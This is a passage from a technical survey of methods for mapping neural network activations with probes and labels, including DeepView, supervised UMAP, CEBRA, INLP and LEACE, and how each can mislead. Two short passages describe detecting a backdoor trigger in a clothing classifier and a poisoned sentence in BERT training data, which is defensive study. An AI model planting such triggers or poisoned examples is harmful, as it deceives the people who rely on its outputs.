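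A stretched map gives a score difference of 2 the same weight wherever it occurs. For a yes-or-no property, moving a score from −1 to 1 reverses the probe's prediction, but moving it from 6 to 8 barely changes the predicted probability. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) instead measures distance by how much a classifier's output changes along the path between two points.

To compare points x and y, their method places evenly spaced points q₀, q₁, …, qₙ on the straight line between them and computes

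d(x, y) = Σ [ (1 − λ) J(f(qₜ₋₁), f(qₜ)) + λ‖qₜ − qₜ₋₁‖ ].

Here f gives the classifier's class probabilities. J is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities P and Q, defined as √[(KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)) / 2], where M is their average. The mixing parameter λ runs from 0 to 1 and is the weight on the ordinary distance, so the classifier has no effect at λ = 1 and alone determines the distances at λ = 0. UMAP then draws a map from the resulting distances.

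The method adds up changes along a path because comparing only the endpoints can be misleading. Two images that a network confidently labels "ship" have nearly the same output, even if every image between them would be labelled "car". The sum counts both the change from ship to car and the change back. The exact definition uses the shortest path, which the method approximates with a straight line to save time.

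Schulz and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes with 91.7% accuracy. They mapped 300 test images and predicted each point's label by a vote among its five nearest neighbours on the map. The vote matched the network's predicted label for 18.3% of points when the map used ordinary distances between images, and for 96.3% when it used DeepView at λ = 0.65.

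That comparison favored DeepView. The ordinary distances compared raw images and used nothing the network had computed, so a map of the network's later activations would have been a fairer baseline. The DeepView distances also included the network's predictions, which the test then used as labels. The score of 96.3% therefore confirms that UMAP preserved the information in those distances, but it is little evidence of how the network arranges images internally.

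In a second experiment, the researchers trained a network on pictures of clothing after adding a small pattern to some images of one class and changing their labels to another. This tampering, called a backdoor, was hard to notice from the network's accuracy, which was 90% on clean test images. On a DeepView map of 600 test images, 20 of them with the pattern, some points in the "trousers" region lay unexpectedly close to the bags. When the researchers inspected these points, they found that the network had classified bags with a pattern in the top right corner as trousers.

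DeepView also colours the background of the map to show the predicted class and the classifier's certainty. It does this by converting a grid of map positions back into inputs and running the classifier on them. Those inputs form a two-dimensional surface in a space with far more dimensions, so the colours don't describe the classifier's behaviour away from that surface.

### The same distance for a linear probe

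For a yes-or-no linear probe, DeepView's classifier term has a simple closed form. Schulz and colleagues prove that at λ = 0 their exact distance equals the Fisher distance divided by √8. *An Information Geometric Framework for Dimensionality Reduction* (Carter, Raich and Hero, 2008) gives the Fisher distance between two distributions in a one-parameter family as the integral of the square root of the Fisher information. Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution responds to a small change in the parameter.

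If the probability of "yes" is p, the Fisher information is 1 / (p(1 − p)). The distance between two activations with probabilities p₁ and p₂ is therefore

∫ dp / √(p(1 − p)) = | 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁ |,

with the integral running from the smaller probability to the larger. Substituting p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) gives the distances for equal steps in the probe score.

| Change in score | Change in probability | Fisher distance |
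|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.500 to 0.881 | 0.87 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.881 to 0.982 | 0.44 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.17 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.998 to 0.9997 | 0.06 |

Under the Fisher distance, the entire range of scores, from minus infinity to plus infinity, has length π. Near the boundary, equal score differences give almost equal distances, so the Fisher distance behaves like a stretch. Far from the boundary, it squeezes the activations together.

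The straight-line approximation costs nothing here. On the line between two activations, the score changes steadily in one direction, so the probability passes once through every value between p₁ and p₂. Any other path must cover the same values, and the straight line is also the shortest path for the ordinary distance. An analyst with a linear probe can skip the intermediate points and compute

(1 − λ)/√8 × | 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁ | + λ‖h₂ − h₁‖.

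With three or more classes, the straight line is generally not the shortest path for the classifier term, and the approximation returns.

At λ = 0, two activations with the same score are at distance zero, however different they are otherwise. For a yes-or-no linear probe, the metric is therefore one-dimensional, and a perfect map of it would be a line of points. UMAP might still draw a curved band or two round islands, but the second dimension would contain no information. Anything meaningful in the second dimension of a DeepView map for such a probe comes from the ordinary distance that the analyst mixed in. The output of a probe for K classes has at most K − 1 dimensions, so the unmixed metric can fill a plane only with three or more classes.

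The squeezing makes confident probes look more decisive than they are. In the 1,000-dimension example, the best probe gives the two classes average scores of 8 and −8, with a standard deviation of 4, so the averages are 4 standard deviations apart. The Fisher distance between those averages is 3.07, but the distance between scores of 8 and 12, one standard deviation apart, is only 0.03. The gap between the classes is now about 97 times as large as that one-standard-deviation step, instead of 4 times, and the map will show two tight clusters with almost no visible structure inside them.

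The Fisher distance also depends on the length of w, which affects the probabilities even when its direction is fixed. If the classes are perfectly separable, an unpenalised probe's weights keep growing during training, and nearly every Fisher distance approaches 0 or π. A heavy penalty keeps the weights small, which brings the distance closer to a plain stretch. The analyst should therefore check on held-out examples that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the activations with p = 0.8 are cases of "yes".

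A regression probe for a numerical property such as birth year needs no such correction. If its errors are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ everywhere, the Fisher information about the predicted value is 1/σ², and integrating its square root gives a Fisher distance of |s₂ − s₁| / σ. This is proportional to the score difference, which stretching the probe direction already uses.

### Choosing the mixture

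The mixing parameter λ has the same weakness as the stretch factor, and its effect also depends on the scale of the ordinary distances. The classifier term is at most π/√8, about 1.11, but ordinary distances can be any size, and in the 1,000-dimension example they average about 77. With λ = 0.65, pairs from different classes are on average only 0.07 standard deviations further apart than pairs from the same class, so the map would still mix the colours. If the analyst first divides the ordinary distances by their average, the same λ gives a gap of about 3.4 standard deviations. A published value of λ is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the scale of the ordinary distances.

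In *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024) largely avoid the problem by using cosine distance, which never exceeds 2, as the ordinary term. They applied DeepView to BERT's summary vector for each input, on seven standard language tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. For each map, they used 250 examples that the classifier had not been trained on and counted how often a vote of the five nearest neighbours disagreed with the classifier's prediction.

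| Weight on ordinary distance, λ | Error, frozen BERT | Error, BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 1% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |

The figures for frozen BERT are averages over the tasks on which its classifier beat chance. That classifier was usually a small three-layer network rather than a linear probe, but the first column still resembles probing a language model for a property it wasn't trained on. The classifier can detect the property, the neighbourhoods hardly reflect it, and a modest weight on the classifier's output is enough to change the map. Fine-tuning already rearranges the activations around the task, so the classifier term then adds little.

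Roberts and colleagues chose the highest λ that kept this error low, which was 0.8 for frozen models and 1 for fine-tuned ones. This rule keeps as much of the ordinary structure as possible, whereas at λ = 0 the map of film reviews lost most of the variation within each class. Schulz and colleagues had chosen 0.65 in a similar way. But the rule also selects for maps that agree with the classifier, so the low error at the chosen λ isn't independent evidence for the classifier.

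A map that agrees with the classifier also reproduces its mistakes. The frozen model's classifier labelled only 80% of film reviews correctly, yet the map showed a clear class structure at λ = 0.8. Colouring the points by true label would show roughly one in five on the wrong side, but colouring them by predicted label would hide these errors, so a caption has to specify which labels the colours represent.

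Two of the study's more practical results did not depend on the changed distances. Both used maps of fine-tuned models, for which the study's rule sets λ = 1, so the classifier determined the background colours but not the positions of the points. In the first, the researchers hid one sentence altered by an attacker in a set of 5,000 examples. They found it on their fifth try by inspecting points in an area where the background colour indicated low certainty. In the second, a map of a model trained on several tasks suggested that the model represented two of them similarly, both of which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers checked this by freezing a model fine-tuned on the larger task and training a new classifier on top for the smaller one. Accuracy on the smaller task was 76%, compared with 68% for a model fine-tuned on that task alone.

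## Training a map on the labels or with a probe loss

Stretching activations along a probe direction changes the distances UMAP starts from, but the layout doesn't use the mapped points' labels. Supervised methods use those labels directly, either by altering the links between neighbours or by penalising the layout when a classifier can't predict a point's label from its position. Both approaches can produce separate clusters even when the labels are unrelated to the activations, so clusters on these maps are weaker evidence that the activations encode the labels than clusters on an ordinary map.

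### How supervised UMAP uses labels

The standard UMAP program, umap-learn, begins by building its usual neighbour graph from the activations, whether or not it has labels. If the labels are categories, it then weakens every link between two activations with different labels by multiplying the link's weight by

e^(−g), where g = 2.5 / (1 − t).

The user chooses a target weight t between 0 and 1. Links between activations with the same label keep their weights. The program then rescales the links at each activation so that the strongest has weight 1 again, and lays out the graph as usual.

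| Target weight t | Weight left on a link between different labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 (the default) | 0.67% |
| 0.8 | 0.0004% |

Setting t to 0 doesn't switch the labels off. For numerical labels, the program builds a second neighbour graph from the labels alone and multiplies the weights of matching links in the two graphs. The value of t controls which graph matters more.

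In the earlier 1,000-dimension example, about 52% of an activation's neighbours share its class. Supervised UMAP at the default setting would keep the links within each class and reduce the weight of links between classes to almost zero, so the map would probably show two separate clusters. Shuffling the labels would probably also give two clusters, because about half of each activation's neighbours would share its new label by chance.

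The rescaling step creates one exception. An activation stays where it was if all its neighbours have a different label from its own, because the program weakens all its links equally and then restores them. If even one neighbour shares its label, the link to that neighbour dominates.

### The comparison with CAMEL

Liu (2024), in *Curvature Augmented Manifold Embedding and Learning*, introduced CAMEL, a relative of UMAP that adds a force based on the curvature of each neighbourhood. Its supervised version attaches the label to each activation as extra coordinates, finds the nearest neighbours, and then discards the label. The squared distance used to find neighbours is

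‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² + [t / (1 − t)]² (D_h / D_y)² ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where D_h and D_y are the average distances between activations and between labels. At t = 0 the label has no effect. At t = 0.5 labels and activations count about equally, and as t approaches 1 only the labels matter.

In the 1,000-dimension example, the label term would separate the classes by an extra 0.23 standard deviations of the squared distance at t = 0.1, 1.2 at t = 0.2, and about 19 at the default of 0.5. The formula resembles the stretch along a probe direction. However, a stretch can only magnify a score computed from the activation, while CAMEL's term adds the same distance between the classes whether the labels are real or random.

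Liu compared CAMEL and UMAP on handwritten digits and on the Swiss roll, a sheet of points rolled up in three dimensions, using weights of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.99. CAMEL's maps changed smoothly with the weight, while UMAP's seemed to change discontinuously, and at large weights UMAP broke the Swiss roll into fragments of a line. UMAP's map at weight 0 also differed from its unsupervised map, most obviously for the digits. Repeated UMAP runs gave different results even with a fixed random seed, which Liu attributes to the implementation.

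For the digits, the link formula predicts the result at weight 0. The evidence for a discontinuity is weaker. It comes from CAMEL's own author, who judged it by eye on two datasets. If UMAP's maps vary from run to run, a few pictures aren't enough to distinguish the effect of the weight from that variation. An analyst who uses supervised UMAP should draw several maps at each weight and compare them with a map from unsupervised UMAP, not with the map at t = 0.

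Liu also tested CAMEL and UMAP with some of the labels hidden. CAMEL separated the classes well with 10% of the labels, while UMAP did not separate them well even with 99%. But CAMEL guesses each missing label by a vote among neighbours, then uses the guesses to build the graph. A well-separated cluster may therefore contain points from other classes whose labels were guessed wrong.

### Inflated accuracy, and an alternative from random forests

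Another family of methods changes each distance according to whether the two labels match. Rhodes (2023), in *Supervised Manifold Learning via Random Forest Geometry-Preserving Proximities*, criticises a formula that other researchers have used to build supervised versions of t-SNE and several older methods. If D is the ordinary distance, the new one is

- √(1 − e^(−D²/c)) for two points with the same label
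- √(e^(D²/c) − a) for two points with different labels

where c sets the scale and a softens the separation. The first expression is always below 1. With a = 0, the second is never below 1, so every pair with matching labels counts as closer than every pair with different labels. A neighbour graph built from these distances separates any labels perfectly, including random ones.

Rhodes objects that the formula distorts the relations between classes, makes classification on the finished map look unrealistically accurate, doesn't handle continuous labels, and can't place new, unlabelled points. The last two objections don't apply to supervised UMAP, which accepts numerical labels and can place unlabelled points on a finished map. The second does apply, since supervised UMAP separated the classes perfectly on a dataset describing cars, although a nearest-neighbour classifier on the full data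 had a cross-validated accuracy of only 0.899.

Rhodes's alternative takes its similarities from a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that each train on a random resample of the data. A tree sorts examples by asking about one variable at a time until each example reaches a leaf. The original measure of similarity was the share of trees in which two examples reach the same leaf. It exaggerates the separation between classes, because it includes trees that trained on the labels of those very examples. The newer measure, RF-GAP, compares each example with the training examples in its leaf, using only trees that didn't train on it. The similarities pᵢⱼ then satisfy

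prediction for i = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ yⱼ,

where the left side is the forest's own prediction for example i, made without using its label. Rhodes made these similarities symmetric and passed them to UMAP, t-SNE and six other methods.

To test the maps, Rhodes trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on each one and compared its accuracy with that of the same classifier on the full data. Rhodes used leave-one-out testing on many datasets, with 20 random starts on each. Unsupervised maps gave lower accuracy than the full data, because two dimensions lose information. Maps from label-conditioned methods generally gave much higher accuracy than the full data, in some cases nearly perfect. Forest-based maps gave accuracy closer to that of the full data, though most were slightly higher.

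Leave-one-out testing doesn't detect the inflation in the label-conditioned maps, because the label withheld from the classifier has already influenced the point's position. Rhodes attributes the small excess of the forest-based maps to random forests being better predictors than nearest neighbours. Making the similarities symmetric may also contribute, because pⱼᵢ comes from trees that could have trained on example i.

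A second test checked whether the variables that matter for classifying the data also determine positions on the map. All the forest-based maps did better than the unsupervised ones, and those that used diffusion methods, which simulate random walks between points, generally did best. The forest also works with numerical labels. On life expectancy data, three unsupervised methods split the countries into developed and developing clusters, while one forest-based map showed a continuous progression.

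Rhodes helped to develop RF-GAP, so independent tests would be valuable, but the case against label-conditioned distances doesn't depend on how well RF-GAP works. One drawback of using the forest on network activations is that its trees split on single coordinates, so rotating the activations changes the forest, whereas an unpenalised linear probe gives the same predictions after any rotation. The forest can also learn nonlinear rules, so the information its map shows may differ from the information a linear probe uses.

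### Adding a readout to the layout

A parametric map computes each point's position from its activation with a function z = f(h), usually a small neural network, instead of letting the points move freely. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner, 2020) trained such a network on UMAP's loss. UMAP suits this because it samples one link at a time, whereas t-SNE must normalise over all pairs of points before each step. Once trained, the network can place a new activation almost as quickly as PCA.

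Because f is a trained network, the analyst can add a second loss. Let a linear readout with weights A and offset c predict a target τᵢ from the map position zᵢ. Training then minimises

L = L_neighbour + β × (1/n) Σ ℓ(Azᵢ + c, τᵢ)

over f, A and c together. Here β is the weight on the readout, and ℓ is the logistic loss for a label or the squared error for a number. Setting β = 0 gives an ordinary parametric map. As β grows, the layout gives up neighbours to make the target easier to read.

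A map can lose some detail simply because a network produces it. In Sainburg and colleagues' tests, parametric and ordinary UMAP had nearly the same trustworthiness, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a map preserves local neighbourhoods. On two-dimensional maps of handwritten digits, parametric UMAP scored 0.957 and ordinary UMAP 0.960. But Huang, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction*, found that parametric versions of four methods blurred the boundaries between digits that the ordinary versions separated. They trace this to weak repulsion between points that aren't neighbours. The effect was weaker for UMAP than for a version of t-SNE adapted for small batches, and adding more than three hidden layers brought little improvement.

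Sainburg and colleagues used convolutional networks for the digits, while Huang and colleagues used plain networks with up to three hidden layers of 100 units. An analyst mapping activations would probably use a plain network, so Huang and colleagues' less favourable result is the safer one to rely on. A readout loss could sharpen blurred boundaries between the labelled classes but would leave other clusters merged, which could make the labelled property look like the main structure in the activations.

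### Where the neighbour loss helped

Sainburg and colleagues tested a joint loss to improve a classifier rather than a map. Their network had shared layers that split into a classifier and a UMAP branch. They first trained the classifier alone, then continued with both losses, using the labelled examples for the classifier and the whole dataset for UMAP. The table gives accuracy with 4 labelled examples, which must mean 4 per class, since the digit classifier could not have reached 81% with only 4 in total.

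| Data | Classifier alone | With neighbour loss, distances in raw data | With neighbour loss, distances in classifier activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.814 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.607 | 0.714 | 0.629 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.199 |
| Birdsong | 0.952 | 0.996 | not tested |
| Gene activity in retinal cells | 0.888 | 0.929 | not tested |

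The neighbour loss helped most when labels were scarce and neighbours in the raw data usually shared a class. With 256 labels per class, it made no difference on the digits and slightly reduced accuracy on clothing. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy at every training set size except the full set, where accuracy rose from 0.905 to 0.913. Photographs with similar pixels often show different things, so the neighbour loss pulled together images that the classifier needed to separate. A vote of the five nearest neighbours on an ordinary UMAP map identified the class of only 19% of the photographs, compared with 95% of the digits.

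The same conflict arises when a probe reads a quiet property. In the 1,000-dimension example, the neighbour loss carries almost no information about the class, so any separation on the map would come from the readout loss. Readers couldn't tell this from the map alone, so an analyst should report β and include a map with β = 0, as with the stretch factor.

For the last column, Sainburg and colleagues built the neighbour graph from the classifier's own activations. Without extra training images, this gave little or no improvement, since the graph largely repeated decisions the classifier had already made. When they also trained the network to keep the same neighbours for altered copies of each image, CIFAR-10 accuracy with 4 labels per class rose to 0.351, compared with 0.281 for a classifier trained on altered images without the neighbour loss. The altered copies gave the network new information,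 namely that some changes to an image don't affect its class. A graph of a classifier's activations adds no such information, so a map that displays the classifier's decisions this way can't independently confirm them.

### True labels or probe scores as the target

The analyst can train the readout to predict either the true labels or the scores of an existing probe. Sainburg and colleagues used only true labels, but the probe's scores are usually the better target when the map is meant to accompany the probe.

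If f is trained on the true labels, it can learn information that the probe does not use. For activations with 4,096 entries, a network with three hidden layers of 100 units has about 430,000 weights, so it could memorise the labels of several thousand activations. Even without memorising, it can use nonlinear information. For the text classifier described earlier, a parametric map trained on the country labels could show two well-separated clusters, although no linear probe can predict the country from that layer.

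A loss that uses probe scores as its target favours maps that preserve those scores, including the mistaken ones. If the probe gives a "no" example a high score, the map should place it among the "yes" examples, where colouring by true label will reveal the error. Training the map this way also doesn't require labels for the mapped points. The analyst can train the probe on one set of activations, score a second set, and build the map from the second set alone. The second set's labels aren't used until the map is coloured, so they provide a fair check.

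The score of a single probe is a linear function of the activation, so if f is flexible enough, it can reduce the readout loss to zero by using the score as one map coordinate. As β grows, the map therefore approaches a plot with the score on one axis and a second axis fitted to minimise the neighbour loss. This is a nonlinear version of the simple score plot, whose second axis was the largest remaining principal component. The extra training is worthwhile only if the new second axis shows something that the principal component doesn't.

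### What two dimensions allow

A linear readout from two coordinates can recover at most two independent combinations of scores. If the readout predicts the scores of a probe with many classes and the loss is squared error, the best possible map uses the first two principal components of those scores. The readout loss, as a share of the total variance, cannot be lower than the share of variance outside those components, which the analyst can calculate before training the map. If ten classes are all equally far apart in the scores, with little variation within each class, the first two components hold only 2/9 (22%) of the variance, and increasing β cannot recover the rest.

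Class labels lead to a different problem when the readout uses one-against-rest classifiers, because a straight line must then separate each class from all the others. If the centre of one class lies inside the polygon formed by the centres of the others, every half-plane that contains it also contains at least one of them, so no line can isolate that class. Every class must therefore be at a corner of a convex polygon, and with many classes the map will look like a ring.

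A map trained this way on the seven days of the week would tend to form a ring even if the network represented the days as seven unrelated points, so the ring may not reflect the network's representation. The order of the days around the ring is better evidence, provided that the readout treated the days as unordered categories. Seven items have 360 circular orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, so calendar order is unlikely to arise by chance. If it recurs across several random starts, it must come from the activations.

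A softmax readout is less restrictive, because it only requires each class to have the highest score in its own region. Nine classes in a three-by-three grid can all meet this requirement, including the class in the middle. An analyst who gets a ring with one-against-rest classifiers should repeat the training with softmax and check whether the ring still appears.

### Choosing neighbours by behaviour

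Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they want to relate recordings of many neurons to what an animal is doing. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, introduced CEBRA, which trains a neural network f to place recordings so that a chosen label determines which ones belong together. For each reference recording x, the method draws one positive example y₊ and several negative examples y₁, …, yₙ, and minimises the average of

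−ψ(x, y₊) + log Σᵢ exp ψ(x, yᵢ).

Here ψ(x, y) is the similarity of f(x) and f(y), divided by a constant. The first term pulls the positive example towards the reference, and the second pushes the negative examples away. If the label is the animal's position, a positive example is a recording from another moment when the animal was in a similar place. Huang and colleagues describe how t-SNE's loss can take almost the same form, with neighbours in the data as the positive examples. CEBRA instead lets the analyst choose the positive examples by behaviour, time, or both.

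Schneider and colleagues applied the method to recordings from the hippocampus of rats running back and forth on a 1.6-metre track. With position and direction as labels, the recordings formed a smooth loop that followed the track in both directions. The loop alone would be weak evidence, since the method used those labels to determine which recordings to pull together. The researchers therefore tried to decode the rat's position from the embedding with a nearest-neighbour method, and repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels.

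| Labels used in training | R² for position | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Position and direction | 73% | 5.8 cm |
| Shuffled | −50% | 44.7 cm |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average position. Two random places on a track of that length are typically about 47 cm apart, so the shuffled embedding contained essentially no information about position. It also looked unstructured, and its training loss stayed much higher. Supervised UMAP would probably fail this control if an analyst judged it only by the islands among its training points. CEBRA can pass because f has to compute each point's position in the embedding from the recording alone.

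Schneider and colleagues also trained a version using only time, with recordings from nearby moments as positive examples. Its embedding resembled the one trained on position, which suggests that the labels didn't create the loop. But the two versions aren't fully independent, because a rat is usually in nearly the same place a moment later.

The decoding results come from a 32-dimensional embedding, but the pictures show only three dimensions. The results support the claim that the trained representation contains position, but they don't measure how much of it a reader could recover from the pictures. In data from a monkey's reaching movements, a 16-dimensional CEBRA embedding predicted the path of the hand on held-out trials with an R² of 88%, compared with 74% for a linear regression on all the neurons. The embedding made information available that the linear regression couldn't use. This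 helps decoding but limits comparisons with linear probes, because the embedding shows more than a probe can detect.

### Language models, and knowledge from outside the network

The supervised comparisons above used data such as images, tables, birdsong, gene activity and recordings from animals, not language-model activations. They support general conclusions about the methods but don't show how well the methods work on a transformer's residual stream.

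A study that does use vectors from language models is Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KG-Neighbor*. They mapped questions from the programming site StackOverflow and from bank customers, using vectors from BERT-base and from the much newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Their method uses neither class labels nor a probe. Instead, another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads each text and extracts facts in the form subject, relation, object. The distance between two texts becomes

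D × (1 − αS),

where D is the cosine distance between their vectors, S is a measure of how many facts they share, and α runs from 0 to 1. With α = 0.7, two texts that share half their facts move 35% closer. UMAP then uses the new distances to choose each text's neighbours.

Kim and colleagues scored each map by how well its clusters matched the dataset's class labels, using normalised mutual information, which ranges from 0 to 1. For each text and image dataset, they compared one encoder whose ordinary map scored low with another whose ordinary map scored higher. With the best-performing measure of shared facts, the score rose by an average of 0.29 for the weaker encoders and 0.04 for the stronger ones. A user should expect smaller gains, because Kim and colleagues picked the best α for each case using the same class labels they scored the maps against. In several cases, raising α further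 replaced more neighbours without improving the score.

The larger gains with weaker encoders show why this method doesn't suit the study of a network's activations. If BERT-base doesn't place related questions together, the facts Claude extracted from the text can still bring them together on the map. The map is then better for browsing the questions, but it shows relations that BERT-base may not represent at all. InfoCIR, the image-search tool described earlier, also adds outside information to its map, in the form of class prototypes.

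Kim and colleagues also examined points whose label differed from that of most of their neighbours. They asked a language model, GPT-5.4, to judge from the text alone whether each of the two labels fitted. One StackOverflow question was about copying files back to svn, a version control system. Its label was "osx", but all 15 of its neighbours had the label "svn", and the model judged that only "svn" fitted. A method that uses the labels to place the points could have moved this question in among the "osx" questions, hiding the labelling error.

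## Removing the probe directions to see what remains

A prominent property can hide unlabelled structure in a map of the activations, so an analyst who already knows about the property may want a map without it. One option is to remove the probe directions from the activations and map what remains. The other is to leave the activations unchanged and use the labels to reduce the property's influence on the layout.

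### Removing one direction

For a probe with weight vector w, the analyst replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − w(w·h) / (w·w).

Every new activation satisfies w·h′ = 0, so the probe gives them all the same score, b. (The score plot described earlier took its second axis from this remainder.) The squared distance between two activations loses only the term (sᵢ − sⱼ)² / ‖w‖², so the map changes only as much as the property affected the distances. Removal is therefore useful for properties that account for a large share of the distances. In the 1,000-dimension example, the probe direction supplies 0.2% of the mean squared distance, and the maps before and after removal would look much the same.

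Removing one probe direction often leaves the property readable, because a new probe can use other directions. In the earlier two-channel example, with Gaussian noise, the best probe is right 99% of the time. Removing its direction leaves one dimension, and a new probe on that dimension is still right about 90% of the time.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeat the removal until no linear classifier works. The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors whose dot product with each of its weight vectors is zero. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has four steps:

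1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project the activations onto its nullspace, which removes every direction it used.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each classifier's weight vectors are perpendicular to those of all earlier classifiers. The sequence of projections is therefore equivalent to one orthogonal projection, which the analyst can also apply to new activations.

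"Null It Out" tested INLP on vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. It ranked common words by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", then took the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning and 7,500 neutral ones. It ran INLP for 35 rounds with a three-class classifier. Each round can remove up to three directions, so the procedure may have removed up to 105 of the 300 dimensions.

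The researchers then drew t-SNE maps of the 2,000 most extreme words of each gender, before INLP and after 3, 18 and 35 rounds. The two groups were distinct at the start and thoroughly mixed at the end. To measure the change, they used k-means to divide the points into two clusters and compared the clusters with the gender groups. They scored the overlap with the V-measure, which is 100% for a perfect match and 0% if the clusters carry no information about gender.

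| Measure | Before INLP | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster overlap, t-SNE positions | 83.88% | 0.44% |
| Cluster overlap, word vectors | 100% | 0.31% |
| Accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy of a small nonlinear network | not reported | 85.0% |

The initial linear accuracy is 100%, as expected, because the labels came from positions along a single direction. The last row shows that gender information remains despite the mixed map and low overlap scores. The overlap scores can miss it because two-cluster k-means detects only one large split. If each gender formed two clumps at opposite corners of a square, the overlap could be close to zero even though nearly every point had the same label as its neighbours.

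Another of their tests measured how strongly the original gender lean of each profession in a list correlated with the original leanings of its 100 nearest words. The correlation was 0.852 before INLP and 0.734 after it. Part of the remaining correlation is legitimate, because words with related meanings lie near each other. "Chemist" is near other science words, many of which originally leaned male. What remains after a removal can therefore still correlate with the label through some other property.

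A single nonlinear classifier can also miss information that remains in the vectors. The small network predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, while a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel did no better than chance on the same vectors.

### Removing the difference between the class averages

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, project out the difference between the class averages, μ₁ − μ₀, instead of a classifier's weight vector. One projection reduced linear accuracy on the male-leaning and female-leaning words to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. The small nonlinear network still classified 81.6% of the words correctly.

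The single projection also disturbed the other structure less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while the 35 rounds of INLP changed 43. Some of INLP's other effects had nothing to do with gender. INLP raised the correlation with human judgements on a word-similarity benchmark from 0.373 to 0.489, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average of 0.478 by following their single projection with 34 random ones.

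An analyst who maps the activations after removing 50 directions with INLP should also map them after removing 50 random directions, as a control. A cluster that appears on both maps can't be attributed to removing the property.

### LEACE

Making the class averages equal defeats a linear probe because every linear score then has the same average in both classes. Since the logistic loss is convex, replacing all the scores with that shared average cannot increase the expected loss. The best linear probe therefore gives every input the same score.

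Belrose and colleagues published a method in 2023, LEACE, that meets this condition while changing the activations as little as possible in mean square. It needs no training loop. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the class averages, m the average activation and Σ_h the covariance matrix of all the activations. For two classes, the solution is

h′ = h − δ [w·(h − m)] / (w·δ), where w = Σ_h⁻¹δ.

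Here w points along the weights of the unpenalised least-squares probe, and δ points along the probe's pattern. LEACE therefore measures the property with the weights but subtracts it along the pattern. The two-channel example shows the difference this makes.

| What the analyst removes | Mean squared change to an activation | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| The probe direction, (1, 2) | 0.53 | about 90% |
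| The difference of averages, (1, 0) | 3.27 | 50% |
| The property, by LEACE | 2.67 | 50% |

Removing the difference-of-averages direction deletes the first channel. LEACE keeps the part of that channel's noise that the second channel predicts, so it changes the activations less. INLP would need a second round here, which would remove the only remaining dimension and leave nothing to map.

Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers average loss, not accuracy. Suppose every activation in one class has the value 0, while activations in the other class have the value −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 is right 95% of the time if the classes are equally common. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own method, since a few outliers can pull an average away from most of its class. They propose a version that uses a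 high-dimensional median, but computing that median exactly takes too long for vectors with hundreds of entries.

The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the averages. In the 1,000-dimension example, with 5,000 activations per class, sampling error tilts the estimated δ slightly away from the true direction. After removal, the best linear probe for new activations would still be right about 62% of the time. The analyst should therefore use held-out points both to test the removal and to draw the map.

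### What nonlinear classifiers can still read

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to three datasets and then trained small neural networks to predict the property it had removed.

| Vectors | Property | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | Male- or female-leaning | 100.0% | 96.3% | 50% |
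| BERT vectors of biographies | Gender of the subject | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Vectors of tweets | African-American or Standard American English | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

The first row is well above the 81.6% and 85.0% from the earlier experiments on GloVe. The studies used different word lists and network training settings, so the gap isn't evidence that LEACE removes less than the other methods.

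A t-SNE or UMAP map can still separate two classes after a successful linear removal, because both methods work from neighbourhoods rather than class averages. The small text classifier described earlier is an extreme case. No linear probe can recover its country label, so linear removal removes almost nothing, and a map could show the groups as clearly afterwards as before.

If the colours stay separated after a removal, the analyst should train a new linear probe on the cleaned activations and test it on held-out ones. A score above chance means the removal was incomplete or the code has a bug. If the probe scores at chance, the activations probably encode the property nonlinearly or encode something else that correlates with it.

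Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried to remove the nonlinear information. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and makes the two classes' distributions as similar as possible. It minimises the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

(average k within class 1) + (average k within class 2) − 2 × (average k between classes),

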